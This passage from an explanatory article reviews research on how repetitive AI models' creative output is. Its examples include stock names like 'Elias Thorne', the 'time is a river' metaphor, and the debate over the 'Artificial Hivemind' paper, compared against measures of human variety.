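Openings and titles repeat too. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and GPT-OSS began 7.9% with "in the hush". Gemma often started with dust motes, the only leading phrase that appeared in just one model family. The requests did not ask for titles, but many poems had one. "The Weight of Light" was the title of 1,219 poems by 11 models, and seven of the ten most repeated titles begin with "The Weight of". Most of those seven titles came mainly from Ministral models.

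### Words the models rarely use

The same collection also contains a great many rare words and rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton used a pronouncing dictionary to find line endings that rhyme within two lines of each other. Even the least varied model, Qwen3 4B, rhymed 3,794 different words in 9,817 different pairs. Gemma 3 27B produced 20,077 different pairs. The researchers write that they at first doubted whether the models could rhyme at all.

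The most frequent 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, and the most frequent 1% of content words accounted for 46% to 62% of content words. In 1,442 human-written poems from the Poetry Foundation, the figures were 12% for rhymes and 25% for content words. The word "lazy" in the title refers to the models having a large vocabulary but relying heavily on a small part of it.

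The human figures are a rough guide at best. The Poetry Foundation publishes selected work by many poets, which dilutes each poet's favorite words in a way that doesn't happen with a single model. In the Matthews and Hamilton comparison, each model also wrote about 49 times as many poems as the human sample contains. A larger collection includes more rare words, so the top 1% of its vocabulary consists of more words and covers more of the text. Under Zipf's law, a rule of thumb by which the word of rank r occurs in proportion to 1/r, the top 1% covers 53% of a text with 10,000 different words and 62% of a text with 100,000. The gap between people and the most varied models is 21 points, compared with 9 points here, so size probably explains only part of it. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model would give a fairer comparison.

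Some of the rare words also aren't real words. GPT-OSS sometimes put hyphens between syllables, so the counting program listed "eting" and "oes", fragments of "fleeting" and "echoes", as vocabulary. OLMo's list includes "donsystem", apparently "don't" with a stray marker in place of the apostrophe. Many of the words that only Ministral models used are French. Only the Gemma family used "initially" and "relatively", which sound more like commentary on a poem than like verse, so the cleaning program may have missed some commentary. The rhyme counts are stronger evidence that the unused variety is real, because both words of a pair had to be in the dictionary, which makes these errors less likely.

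### What the counts leave out

A word count doesn't separate a word's different meanings. "Conductor" can mean a musician or a railway employee, and "keeper" can refer to a beekeeper. "Baker" is also a common surname, which could raise its rate in novels and make the models' bakers look less unusual than they are. "Light" may be a lamp, a verb or the opposite of heavy. This ambiguity is a serious problem for any claim that models return to light as a theme, but it matters little for "lighthouse", which has one ordinary meaning.

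Having a model extract the names solves some of these problems but creates others. In the study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B's favorite name was "Abenteurer" (German for "adventurer"), followed by "Wizard". That model seldom names its characters, so its result rests on about 30 names. Across the study, 31% of the extracted characters had no proper name and did not count toward the match rate. A model that always wrote about an unnamed "old fisherman" would therefore score as perfectly varied.

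Using human judgment still requires such choices. The same researchers also looked for stock sentence openings, and one of them reviewed 80 frequent candidates. They report that 94% were confirmed clichés, but this excludes 16 candidates the reviewer was unsure about. Counting those as unconfirmed lowers the figure to 75%.

Recurring plots and themes are even harder to detect by matching text. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes research on story structure at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, which found that AI stories tend to over-explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot. Model families also differed: ChatGPT overused dream sequences, and Gemini spent too long describing characters. These habits would remain if every lighthouse in the stories were replaced with a bakery, even though the word counts would change.

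### Elias Thorne

Readers had noticed one of the names before researchers published any counts. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, the software engineer Daniel May spotted the full name "Elias Thorne" early in 2026. Google's search statistics showed no interest in it until late 2025, then a sharp rise. This shows that people were coming across the name, but not how often models write it. May asked several chatbots, including Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini, to tell a story, and their stories frequently began with lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers. By then the name had spread to self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites. *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that May found Elias Thorne named as the author on the cover of a handbook about alternative cancer treatments.

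Dellinger also reports that Elias the lighthouse keeper appears in two-thirds of the 20,000 stories, which can't be right, because only 26.5% of them contain the name Elias. The error comes from Hamilton and Mimno's figure of 66.6%, which counts stories where "lighthouse", "Elias" and "keeper" appear "in some combination", meaning at least one of the three words. *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* reports the figure correctly.

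The lighthouse study doesn't show how many of its characters named Elias had the surname Thorne, because the extracting model was instructed to leave out surnames. Mozo Quesada and colleagues kept full names. In one of their experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite proposed five sets of names for each story, with a probability for each set, and a program drew one set. Elias Thorne was the most frequent name in that run.

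## Testing whether different models give the same answer

Counting words can show that lighthouses recur, but it misses answers that express the same idea in different words, such as "Time is a river" and "the hours flow past like water". Jiang and colleagues compared models on many kinds of request, so they measured similarity in meaning. They concluded that models from different companies behave like an "Artificial Hivemind". Their paper appeared in October 2025 and won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

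In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined the evidence, partly using answers that the original team had shared. They argue that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, without arguing that models are varied. The two teams agree on most of the raw numbers but disagree about what to compare them with.

### Requests from real users

The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues selected 37,426 English requests of 15 to 200 characters and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify them by whether they allow more than one good answer. This produced 26,070 open-ended requests and 8,817 with a single right answer. Infinity-Chat consists of the open-ended requests and human ratings of some answers. About 58% of its requests are for creative content and 15% are for help with brainstorming.

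The team tested more than 70 models on 100 of these prompts, after people had confirmed that each prompt was open-ended. The main results cover 25 models, the largest or strongest from the major families. Each of these 25 answered every prompt 50 times at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9, for a total of 125,000 answers.

Few of the prompts resemble "Write about anything you want". One asks for two or three sentences advertising slim iPhone cases with bold designs, and another asks what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. These prompts have many acceptable answers, but they fix the subject and often the format. Two competent iPhone case ads will both mention phones, slimness and bold designs, whoever writes them. The dispute is largely about how much of the measured similarity comes from what the prompts specify.

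### From texts to a similarity score

An embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, works like a set of coordinates. Developers train embedding models so that texts with related meanings get coordinates in similar directions. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 when both point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

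Real embeddings have more than a thousand coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an embedding model gives "Time is a river" the coordinates (4, 3), "Time is a stream that carries us" (3, 4), and "Time is a thief" (0, 5). All three have length 5. The river and the stream score (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/25, or 0.96. The river and the thief score 0.60, and the stream and the thief 0.80. The average pairwise similarity is therefore 0.79. The average would be the same if every pair scored 0.79, but then no text would stand out as the thief does here.

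Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers for each combination of model and prompt, then averaged the similarity of all 1,225 pairs of answers using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the combinations and 0.9 in about 44%. These figures measure repetition within each model.

To measure inter-model homogeneity, the study compared different models' answers to the same prompt. Average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's qwen-max, scored 0.82, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81. For comparison, answers drawn at random from the whole collection, usually to unrelated prompts, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

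### How similar two different ideas already are

The reference point compares answers to different prompts, which might be a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced it and found a median of about 0.11, with only one pair in 2,000 above 0.8. This makes 0.8 look more unusual than it is for answers to the same prompt, since any two sensible ones will score higher than such a pair because they at least share a subject and usually a format.

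As a stricter baseline, the team used pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The original team had supplied the answers, which came from 43 models with downloadable weights. The team identified different ideas in two ways. For 50 prompts, an algorithm grouped the answers' embeddings into clusters, and answers from different clusters counted as different ideas. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers each and assigned each answer to one core idea. The first method is somewhat circular because it uses the embeddings both to separate the ideas and to score them. The second avoids this but relies on a language model's judgment of what counts as a separate idea.

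| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, same model, any ideas | – | 81% | 61% |

In the last row, from Jiang and colleagues, an effect remains under the stricter baseline. Their pairs exceed 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different labels.

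That ratio is rougher than it looks. The 61% comes from a run with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, so ordinary sampling would probably give a higher figure. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of pairs, but their chart appears to sort whole sets of answers by their averages, as their main test did. A set averaging 0.81 would then count in full even if many of its pairs fell below 0.8. Most importantly, the row compares answers from a single model, while the baseline pools answers from 43 models, so the remaining effect is mainly evidence that individual models repeat themselves.

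For different models, the closest comparison is between the average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 and the baseline medians of 0.70 and 0.72. The least similar models in the original study were about as far apart as two different ideas, and the most similar were about 0.1 closer. This gap is much smaller than the one between 0.8 and 0.11, and some of it could come from the choice of prompts. With the clustering method, the typical similarity of different ideas ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another. With a single threshold of 0.8, ideas must therefore be nearly identical to pass on some prompts, while even different ideas can pass on others.

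Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how well the score detects a shared idea. A randomly drawn pair of answers with the same idea has a higher cosine similarity than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score partly reflects ideas, but also wording, length and format.

The stricter baseline also has a weakness, because it excludes every pair that shares an idea, and independent writers would sometimes share one. It therefore gives a minimum similarity for answers to the same prompt, but can't show how similar the answers of a varied group of writers would be. In announcing the award, the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), where Jiang is a doctoral student, wrote that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten unique responses, but neither team measured whether they would.

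### Rivers and weavers

The best-known example in the original paper is the prompt for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers from 25 models as points on a plane. Most fell into a group around "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver.

A two-dimensional plot of embeddings can mislead because it leaves out some of the variation. The researchers used principal component analysis to keep only the two directions in which the points spread out most. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected new metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the top two directions accounted for only 25% to 41% of the spread. In the 43-model collection, they accounted for about 18% of the spread in the metaphors about time.

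Clustering algorithms that use more of the coordinates didn't produce a stable number of groups either. On the 43-model collection, one method found 42 groups, another found five, a third found four, and some deliberately coarse settings produced exactly two. Because the count depends so heavily on the method, these results show little except that the data don't obviously divide into two groups.

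Reading the answers is more informative. A metaphor's vehicle is what the subject is compared to, such as the river in "time is a river." The team labeled the vehicles in 15 answers by hand as examples, and Claude Fable 5 labeled the rest of their 750 new answers about time. It then labeled the 2,150 answers in the 43-model collection the same way.

| Vehicle | New answers, 15 models | Original team's answers, 43 models |
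|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Currency | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Train | 4.1% | 1.6% |

The shares in the first column add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several metaphors. In both columns, one vehicle is far more common than any of the many others. The weaver is not the second most common vehicle in either column.

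A separate run of the labeling model, without access to the existing labels, gave the same main vehicle for 100 of 100 new answers and 96 of 100 original ones. No person repeated the check, but a reader can easily confirm whether an answer mentions a river. The finer distinctions are more arbitrary. For example, the labels separate the ocean and the tide from the river, and merging them would make the leading vehicle slightly more common.

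The labels don't quite show that the original picture was wrong about its own data, because they cover the 43-model collection rather than the set of 25 models in the picture. Nobody has published labels for that smaller set. Weavers may have been more common in it, since they were common in Kwon and Zou's answers with the chat template.

Replacing two clusters with one dominant vehicle makes the models look more alike. It also provides a test of likeness between models that needs no embeddings. Only 146 of the 750 new answers do not mention a river. By the counting argument used for the contemplative essays, at least 10 of the 15 models therefore compared time to a river in half or more of their answers. In the original team's collection, at least 35 of the 43 models did.

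### Counting the vehicles that matter

A list of 37 vehicles sounds varied, but most of them are rare. The effective number of vehicles takes this into account. If vehicle i has a share pᵢ, the effective number is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy from the earlier discussion of mode collapse, measured with natural logarithms. Taking the exponential converts it to a count. Two equally common vehicles give an effective number of 2, and ten give 10. The five story settings in the first section, with "lighthouse" at 0.60, have an effective number of about 3.2.

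Schaeffer and colleagues calculated 6.23 for their new answers. However, 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors for the user to choose from, and each listed metaphor counts separately. Those 132 answers contain 612 of the 1,229 vehicles counted. Three Gemini models wrote 125 of these lists, and OpenAI's models wrote none.

Of the other 617 answers, one asserted nothing the labeling rules recognized, and the rest each committed to a single metaphor. Among those, the river accounts for 85.1%, the thief 5.2%, the weaver 3.9%, the sculptor 3.6%, and seven other vehicles together 2.3%. With those seven treated as one category, the terms in the sum are 0.137, 0.153, 0.126, 0.119 and 0.086. They add up to about 0.62, whose exponential is 1.86. Two of these answers drawn at random have the same vehicle about 73% of the time.

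The two figures reflect different experiences. Someone who receives a menu sees several alternatives at once, often including the river, while someone who asks one of the other models for a metaphor will probably get a river. Of the 37 vehicles, 26 appear only in menus, so the long tail comes mostly from a few models' habit of offering menus. It does not show that every model would eventually produce the same alternatives if asked often enough.

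The same thing happened in the original team's collection. The effective number was 7.11 with all 43 models, but one of them, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, tended to answer with long brainstorming lists. Without that model, the effective number fell to 2.05, and the share of answers with a weaver or tapestry fell from 3.3% to 1.5%.

### Whether time is a typical topic

Sameness is easier to find in answers about time than in answers about most of the other topics. For each of the 12 topics, Claude Fable 5 sorted samples of 100 answers by their main idea. The most common idea accounted for 72% of answers about change, 68% about time and 63% about the Internet. For the other nine topics, which included love, food and silence, it accounted for between 23% and 42%. Answers about nature were the most varied, with an effective number of ideas of 4.9, compared with 1.6 for time.

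We therefore can't learn much about the typical request from a result about time. Still, 23% is not a low share for one idea when the prompt allows almost anything and the answers came from 15 models. Whether it is unusually high depends on how often people would choose the same idea.

The metaphors about time also show how far cosine similarity can depart from the reader's impression. Schaeffer and colleagues report the average spread of the answers, which is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs, counting each answer with itself. For time, the spread was 0.301 across the whole pool and 0.144 within a model, so the average similarities were 0.699 and 0.856. One pair in 15 comes from the same model. If x is the average similarity between different models, then

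0.699 = 0.856/15 + 14x/15,

which gives x ≈ 0.69. Four-fifths of the answers mention a river, yet answers from different models are on average no more similar than the pairs of different ideas in the earlier table. The prompts are not the same, and the menus lower the average because they differ from single metaphors in length and layout. Even so, a researcher who saw only the 0.69 could easily conclude that the models had different ideas about time.

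### Fifty similar answers from eight models

Jiang and colleagues also tried to measure how hard it is to tell one model's answers from another's. For each prompt, they pooled all 1,250 answers, took the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. If each model had its own distinct kind of answer, all 50 could come from one model. On average, they came from about eight models, and for some prompts from more than ten.

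The opposite extreme is missing from that comparison. If the name of the model made no difference at all, the 50 answers would be like a random draw from the pool. Any particular model has written 50 of the 1,250 answers, so the chance that a random draw of 50 includes none of them is

C(1200, 50) / C(1250, 50) ≈ 0.125,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. On average, 25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 21.9, of the 25 models would be present. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, eight lies between the two extremes and somewhat nearer to full separation than to full mixing.

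Neither extreme is realistic, because the 50 most similar answers are by definition not a random draw, and 25 varied human writers would not produce a count of exactly one. The count also describes only the most crowded part of the pool. If eight models shared one stock answer and the other 17 each wrote something different, the count could still be eight. Some of the eight may also be closely related, since the 25 models include several from the same company.

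The same caution applies to the most striking examples in the original paper, where two models used the same words. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, Alibaba's qwen-max and qwen-plus both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Because both models come from the same developer, the match is weak evidence about models from rival companies. The overlap between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, is stronger evidence. Both began sentences about the phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our" and used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching". The prompt included "iPhone" and "bold", but not "elevate" or "eye-catching".

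Schaeffer and colleagues reply that people's answers also match when a request has an obvious answer, such as completing "as busy as a". A nine-word motto is a less obvious answer than "bee". But the 25 models produced 75 million pairs of answers in which two different models responded to the same prompt, so a few pairs would be identical even if such matches were very rare. The share of pairs with identical wording would be better evidence than the examples.

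### Claims that have changed and claims that remain

The current text of the original paper is more cautious than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote in their critique. One quoted passage says that the answers about time "form just two primary clusters". The current caption describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", which is a claim about the picture, not the ideas. The current text also describes the score for unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence".

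The third change is to the proposed remedy. The quoted passage reads "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", while the current text presents methods that don't require retraining as an important part of the solution and training as "another crucial component". With each change, the paper concedes a point made in the critique, whether or not the critique prompted it. The measurements are the same in both versions, including the 79% and the eight models.

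The original claim with the strongest support is that individual models repeat themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 mostly newer models and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model, close to the original result. A shared format alone could explain that score, but the labels show that many answers also repeat the same idea, at least when the subject is time.

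Different models also give similar answers to some prompts, since most models in both collections chose the river. How similar their answers are across ordinary requests is less certain, because the original scores don't distinguish similarity between models from the effect of sharing a prompt, and no one has labeled the ideas in all 100 test prompts. Evidence from outside the dispute suggests that sharing a prompt doesn't fully explain the similarity. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) used the same embedding model on 390 other prompts and found an average similarity of 0.750 between different models, compared with 0.657 between different people.

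The claim that metaphors about time form two clusters of ideas does not hold in general. The argument that only training can fix the sameness does not hold either, because it relied on the failure of one sampling method, and rewording the prompt increased the measured variety in the new tests.

### Telling the models apart

Although models give similar answers, a trained classifier can easily identify which model wrote a text. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on the remaining 1,000. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

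To find out what gave the models away, they altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting alone, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| First token only | about 50% |
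| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Much of the evidence that distinguishes the models is in everyday wording. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to refer back to the request with phrases like "based on the text". Claude also used "the" and "and" less often than the other models. Formatting also helped distinguish them, since GPT-4o put key points in bold more often. These habits have little to do with the ideas in an answer.

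A classifier can also combine many differences that are too small for a reader to notice. Suppose a common word makes up 5% of one model's words and 6% of another's. In a 300-word answer, that means about 15 uses against 18, with a random variation of about 4. Guessing the model from this word alone would be right about 65% of the time. With 25 such words that vary independently, accuracy would rise to about 97%. Real word counts are not independent, so a classifier would need more words, but it could tell the two models apart even if they proposed the same idea in every answer.

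A classifier can therefore tell models apart accurately even when they share ideas. If two models both compare time to a river, but one always begins with "Certainly" and the other never does, the first word is enough to identify the model. A classifier given only the thing time was compared to would do badly on the single-metaphor answers, because that thing would be the same in 85% of them. The lighthouse stories likewise shared a setting but had distinctive names.

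But the differences go beyond style. The classifier still identified the model 58% of the time from summaries, which remove most of the original wording. Its 91% accuracy on paraphrases is weaker evidence that the models' ideas differ, because a paraphrase usually keeps the order of the points and much of the level of detail. The prompts covered a broad range of instructions and dialogues, so the result doesn't show how much the models' ideas differ on creative requests in particular.

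Sun and colleagues also used classifiers to test which models write alike. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five models and left out one of the six each time, training a classifier on the rest. The classifier then had to attribute the left-out model's answers to one of the models in its training data. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to GPT-4o, and it most often chose GPT-4o for Claude and Gemini as well. Because the classifier had no "none of these" option, the result shows which of the other models was closest, but not how close it was. When the researchers included Grok in the training, a classifier distinguished Grok's answers from GPT-4o's 97.7% of the time.

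## Comparing the variety of models' writing with people's

People also give stock answers. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that repeatedly uses this metaphor may have lost the ability to produce alternatives, or it may just be writing as people do. Human answers to the same prompt could help show which explanation is right, but Jiang and colleagues didn't collect any.

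### What a fair comparison needs

The people and the models need the same prompts, because some prompts lead almost anyone to a predictable answer. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) scored how predictable stories were and found a correlation of 0.48 between the scores for people's stories and for GPT-4's stories on the same prompts. If the people had more inspiring prompts, a researcher would wrongly attribute variety that came from the prompts to the writers.

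The comparison also needs many human writers, and their backgrounds matter. In a survey of American undergraduates from around 2004, which Parikh used as a reference, 66% gave the United States as their first answer when asked to name a country. Students from 20 countries would have given far more varied answers.

Length matters because longer answers tend to look more alike. Suppose people list uses for a brick, any two uses from different lists have an average similarity of s, and a list's embedding is roughly the average of the embeddings of its n items. Two lists then have a similarity of about

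ns / (1 + (n − 1)s).

With s = 0.25, lists of five uses score 0.63 and lists of ten score 0.77, although the individual ideas are equally varied.

Finally, the comparison requires answers that people wrote themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants on three prompts, suspected that a model had written most of the submissions, and discarded the results. Texts written before chatbots avoid this problem, but models may have trained on them.

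### One model against many people

A common design compares repeated answers from one model with single answers from several people. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 models. They counted two answers as distinct only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers in ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. For 100 of the prompts, the eight researchers each wrote one answer per prompt, and these were more varied than most models' answers. All eight worked or studied at the same institution, so they treated the variety of their answers as a low estimate for people in general.

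One person answering ten times would repeat things too. A person whose favorite tree is the oak might name it every time, while ten people would name several trees.

This bias would tend to make one model look narrower than a group of people even if every model were exactly as varied as a person. This is because answers from different sources, whether models or people, cannot have a higher average cosine similarity than answers from the same source, just as two models cannot match each other more often than they match themselves on average.

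Davey and colleagues found that repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, which is 0.200 higher than the average for answers from different people. The gap was 0.093 for answers from different models, so more than half of the first gap comes from resampling a single model.

The remaining gap appeared in 245 of the 253 pairs of models, which were more alike than the average pair of people. The other eight pairs all included very small models that wrote incoherent text in some languages. People were more alike than models in only one of the 13 languages, Basque. Length could still affect the comparison, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the people's. Cutting all texts to 500 characters hardly changed the gap for repeated answers from one model, but Davey and colleagues did not run this check on answers from different models.

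They also defend the one-model comparison on the grounds that most people hear from many other people but consult the same model, so a model that is narrower than a crowd can narrow the ideas of everyone who uses it. This design suits predicting what happens when a whole class asks one chatbot for essay ideas, but supporting a claim that models as a group are less varied than people requires writing from different models.

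### Stories written from the same prompt

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 prompts from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, with two human stories for each. They kept only stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. The two stories for each prompt had to be posted within 15 minutes of each other, which gave the second writer little chance to react to the first. Ten models each wrote two stories per prompt, under a word limit.

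The similarity test used triplets of stories written from the same prompt. A judge read one story as a reference, then chose which of the other two had the closer narrative. Readers in India and Nigeria judged 100 triplets, one reader from each country per triplet, and the two agreed 86% of the time. The table shows the four kinds of triplet whose results are relevant to variety.

| Reference by | Candidates by | Triplets | Closer candidate |
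|---|---|---|---|
| a model | the same model, a person | 7 | same model, 100% |
| a model | a different model, a person | 28 | different model, 91.1% |
| a model | the same model, a different model | 18 | same model, 88.9% |
| a person | another person, a model | 11 | model, 72.7% |

The objection about resampling doesn't apply to the 91.1% figure, since all three stories come from different sources. The figure doesn't prove that people are more varied, because models and people might write two separate kinds of story that are equally varied. In that case, though, a human reference would usually be closer to the other human story, and the readers usually chose the model's.

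A simple geometric picture fits both results. It treats the stories as points around a shared center, with an average squared distance from that center of v for people's stories and w for models'. The average squared distance is then 2v between two people's stories, v + w between a person's and a model's, and 2w between two models'. If w is smaller than v, models' stories are closer on average to a reference story, whether a person or a model wrote it. Thennal D K and Hatzel likewise describe the large models as converging on a "mean" narrative, which resembles individual human stories but lacks the variety among them.

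The human judgments alone are too few to establish this. The 72.7% is 8 of 11 triplets, and tossing a coin for each triplet would favor the model in 8 or more of them 11% of the time. The researchers therefore automated the judging. GPT-5 reduced each story to its themes, actions and outcomes, and a program compared embeddings of these summaries. The program's choices matched the readers' 82% of the time, close to the 86% agreement between readers.

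This method covered 53,240 triplets. When a person had written the reference, the other person's story beat a model's only 30.8% of the time. When a model had written the reference, the human candidate won between 9.2% and 16.8% of the time, depending on the model. For most of the larger models, the model's own second story won 80% to 90% of its comparisons. This is not directly comparable with the human 30.8%, because it involves two stories from the same model rather than from two different people. The 9.2% to 16.8% range has much less of this problem, because in nine out of ten of those comparisons the rival candidate came from a different model than the reference.

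The type of model mattered too. In a separate test, GPT-5 judged the triplets directly, and the researchers kept only its most confident verdicts. The human reference was closer to the other human story in 6.8% of cases when the model's story came from a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. This rose to 21.6% for mid-sized open models and 50% for small OLMo models. The small models' stories also resembled one another, but they were less like the human ones. The human stories, taken from a forum, date from 2014 to 2024, so a model may have written some of the later ones.

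Another way to answer the objection is to use as many models as people. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) did this in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* because earlier work had treated one model at several temperatures as if it were several people. They asked 60 people and 60 models to write a story of at most five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The instructions also ruled out the most obvious plot.

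Each person and each model wrote one story for each of four sets of words. After the researchers removed unusually short and long stories, 431 remained. The human stories were more varied in wording and meaning. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the human stories. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which probably explains some of the difference.

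### Plots that return in different words

Xu and colleagues studied repetition in the events of a story. In Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", a man who is lost on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. The researchers stopped the story just before the policeman's reply and had GPT-4 continue it 100 times. None of the continuations resembled Kafka's ending. In 50, the policeman said to take the second left, and in 18, the second right. In 16, a bakery was a landmark.

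They then developed a score for how rarely a plot element recurs. They cut a story into segments of 30 or 50 words and had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point. GPT-4 checked whether each continuation contained a plot element similar to the one in a later segment, ignoring details such as names. If pᵢⱼ is the share of continuations from point j that repeat segment i, the score for segment i is

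Σⱼ 0.9ʲ (−ln pᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ 0.9ʲ,

where j runs over the points before segment i. The weights 0.9ʲ count repetition more heavily when the model has seen less of the story. An element that appears in 10 of the 20 continuations contributes 0.69 before weighting, and one that appears only once contributes 3.0.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so elements that never recur need a substitute value. In a story that Xu and colleagues print with its scores, several segments score 13.82, which corresponds to a probability of one in a million. The first repeat therefore lowers the score by almost 11 points, while going from one repeat to 20 lowers it by only 3.

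They applied the score to 100 human texts and to stories that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same openings. Half of the human texts were WritingPrompts stories posted by 2018, and half were Wikipedia summaries of television episodes from 2023. Human texts scored higher in both groups, by more than 6 points in the comparison with Llama 3. A plot element repeated once scores only 3 points higher than one repeated 20 times, so most of that gap must come from human plot elements that never recurred in the models' continuations.

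The researchers tested whether Llama 3 was only repeating itself by scoring 40 of its stories against continuations by GPT-4, another company's model. The scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the forum stories, so most of what Llama 3 repeated also appeared in GPT-4's continuations. The test covered only this pair of models.

Another problem is that the human texts were also scored against models' continuations. If ten people had all invented the same twist and the models never did, all ten would get the highest score for originality. The high human scores therefore show that people's plots are hard for models to reproduce, but not that those plots differ from one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel's human pairs provide some of the missing evidence, but with only two writers per prompt.

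### Short answers

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) used three standard creativity tests, whose fixed formats make it easier to separate an answer's content from its style. One test asks for creative uses of an everyday object. Another gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, built by adding whatever word comes to mind next. The third asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

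The study compared 102 people with seven models, each from a different developer, so no model's repeated answers could create the gap between people and models. The table converts the study's average distances between participants into cosine similarities.

| Task | Different models | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.541 | 0.262 |
| Uses for an object, one-word uses only | 0.292 | 0.150 |
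| Chain of associations | 0.466 | 0.165 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.335 | 0.181 |

Scoring each answer separately would not have shown this. On the object task, the models' average originality score was 0.711, slightly above the people's 0.696.

Length explains at most part of the gap. Models at first described each use in more words than people did, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the lengths were similar. When they then kept only one-word uses, the gap fell from 0.279 to 0.142. Neither step controls for the number of uses in a list. But every list in the unrelated-words task has ten words, and the models' lists were still more alike than people's.

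The human data also look reliable. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of 114 participants who had answered suspiciously fast or failed attention checks. They compared the rest with people who had taken the same tests in person before chatbots were common. Variety was slightly higher in the new group on two tests and slightly lower on the third. The main weakness is the small number of models. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and those pairs are not independent, so the paper's tiny p-values overstate how certain the result is for models in general. A journal version published in 2026, *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, reached the same conclusion.

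Switching to another company's model may not give a user much more variety. In a further test on uses for objects, responses from five models in Meta's Llama family had an average similarity of 0.559, compared with 0.555 for responses from different developers' models.

Parikh's one-word census needs no embeddings because it only checks whether answers match. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the 105 models with published records of the first word people gave. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of people's. For trees, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. The clearest exception was countries, since the models rarely named the United States.

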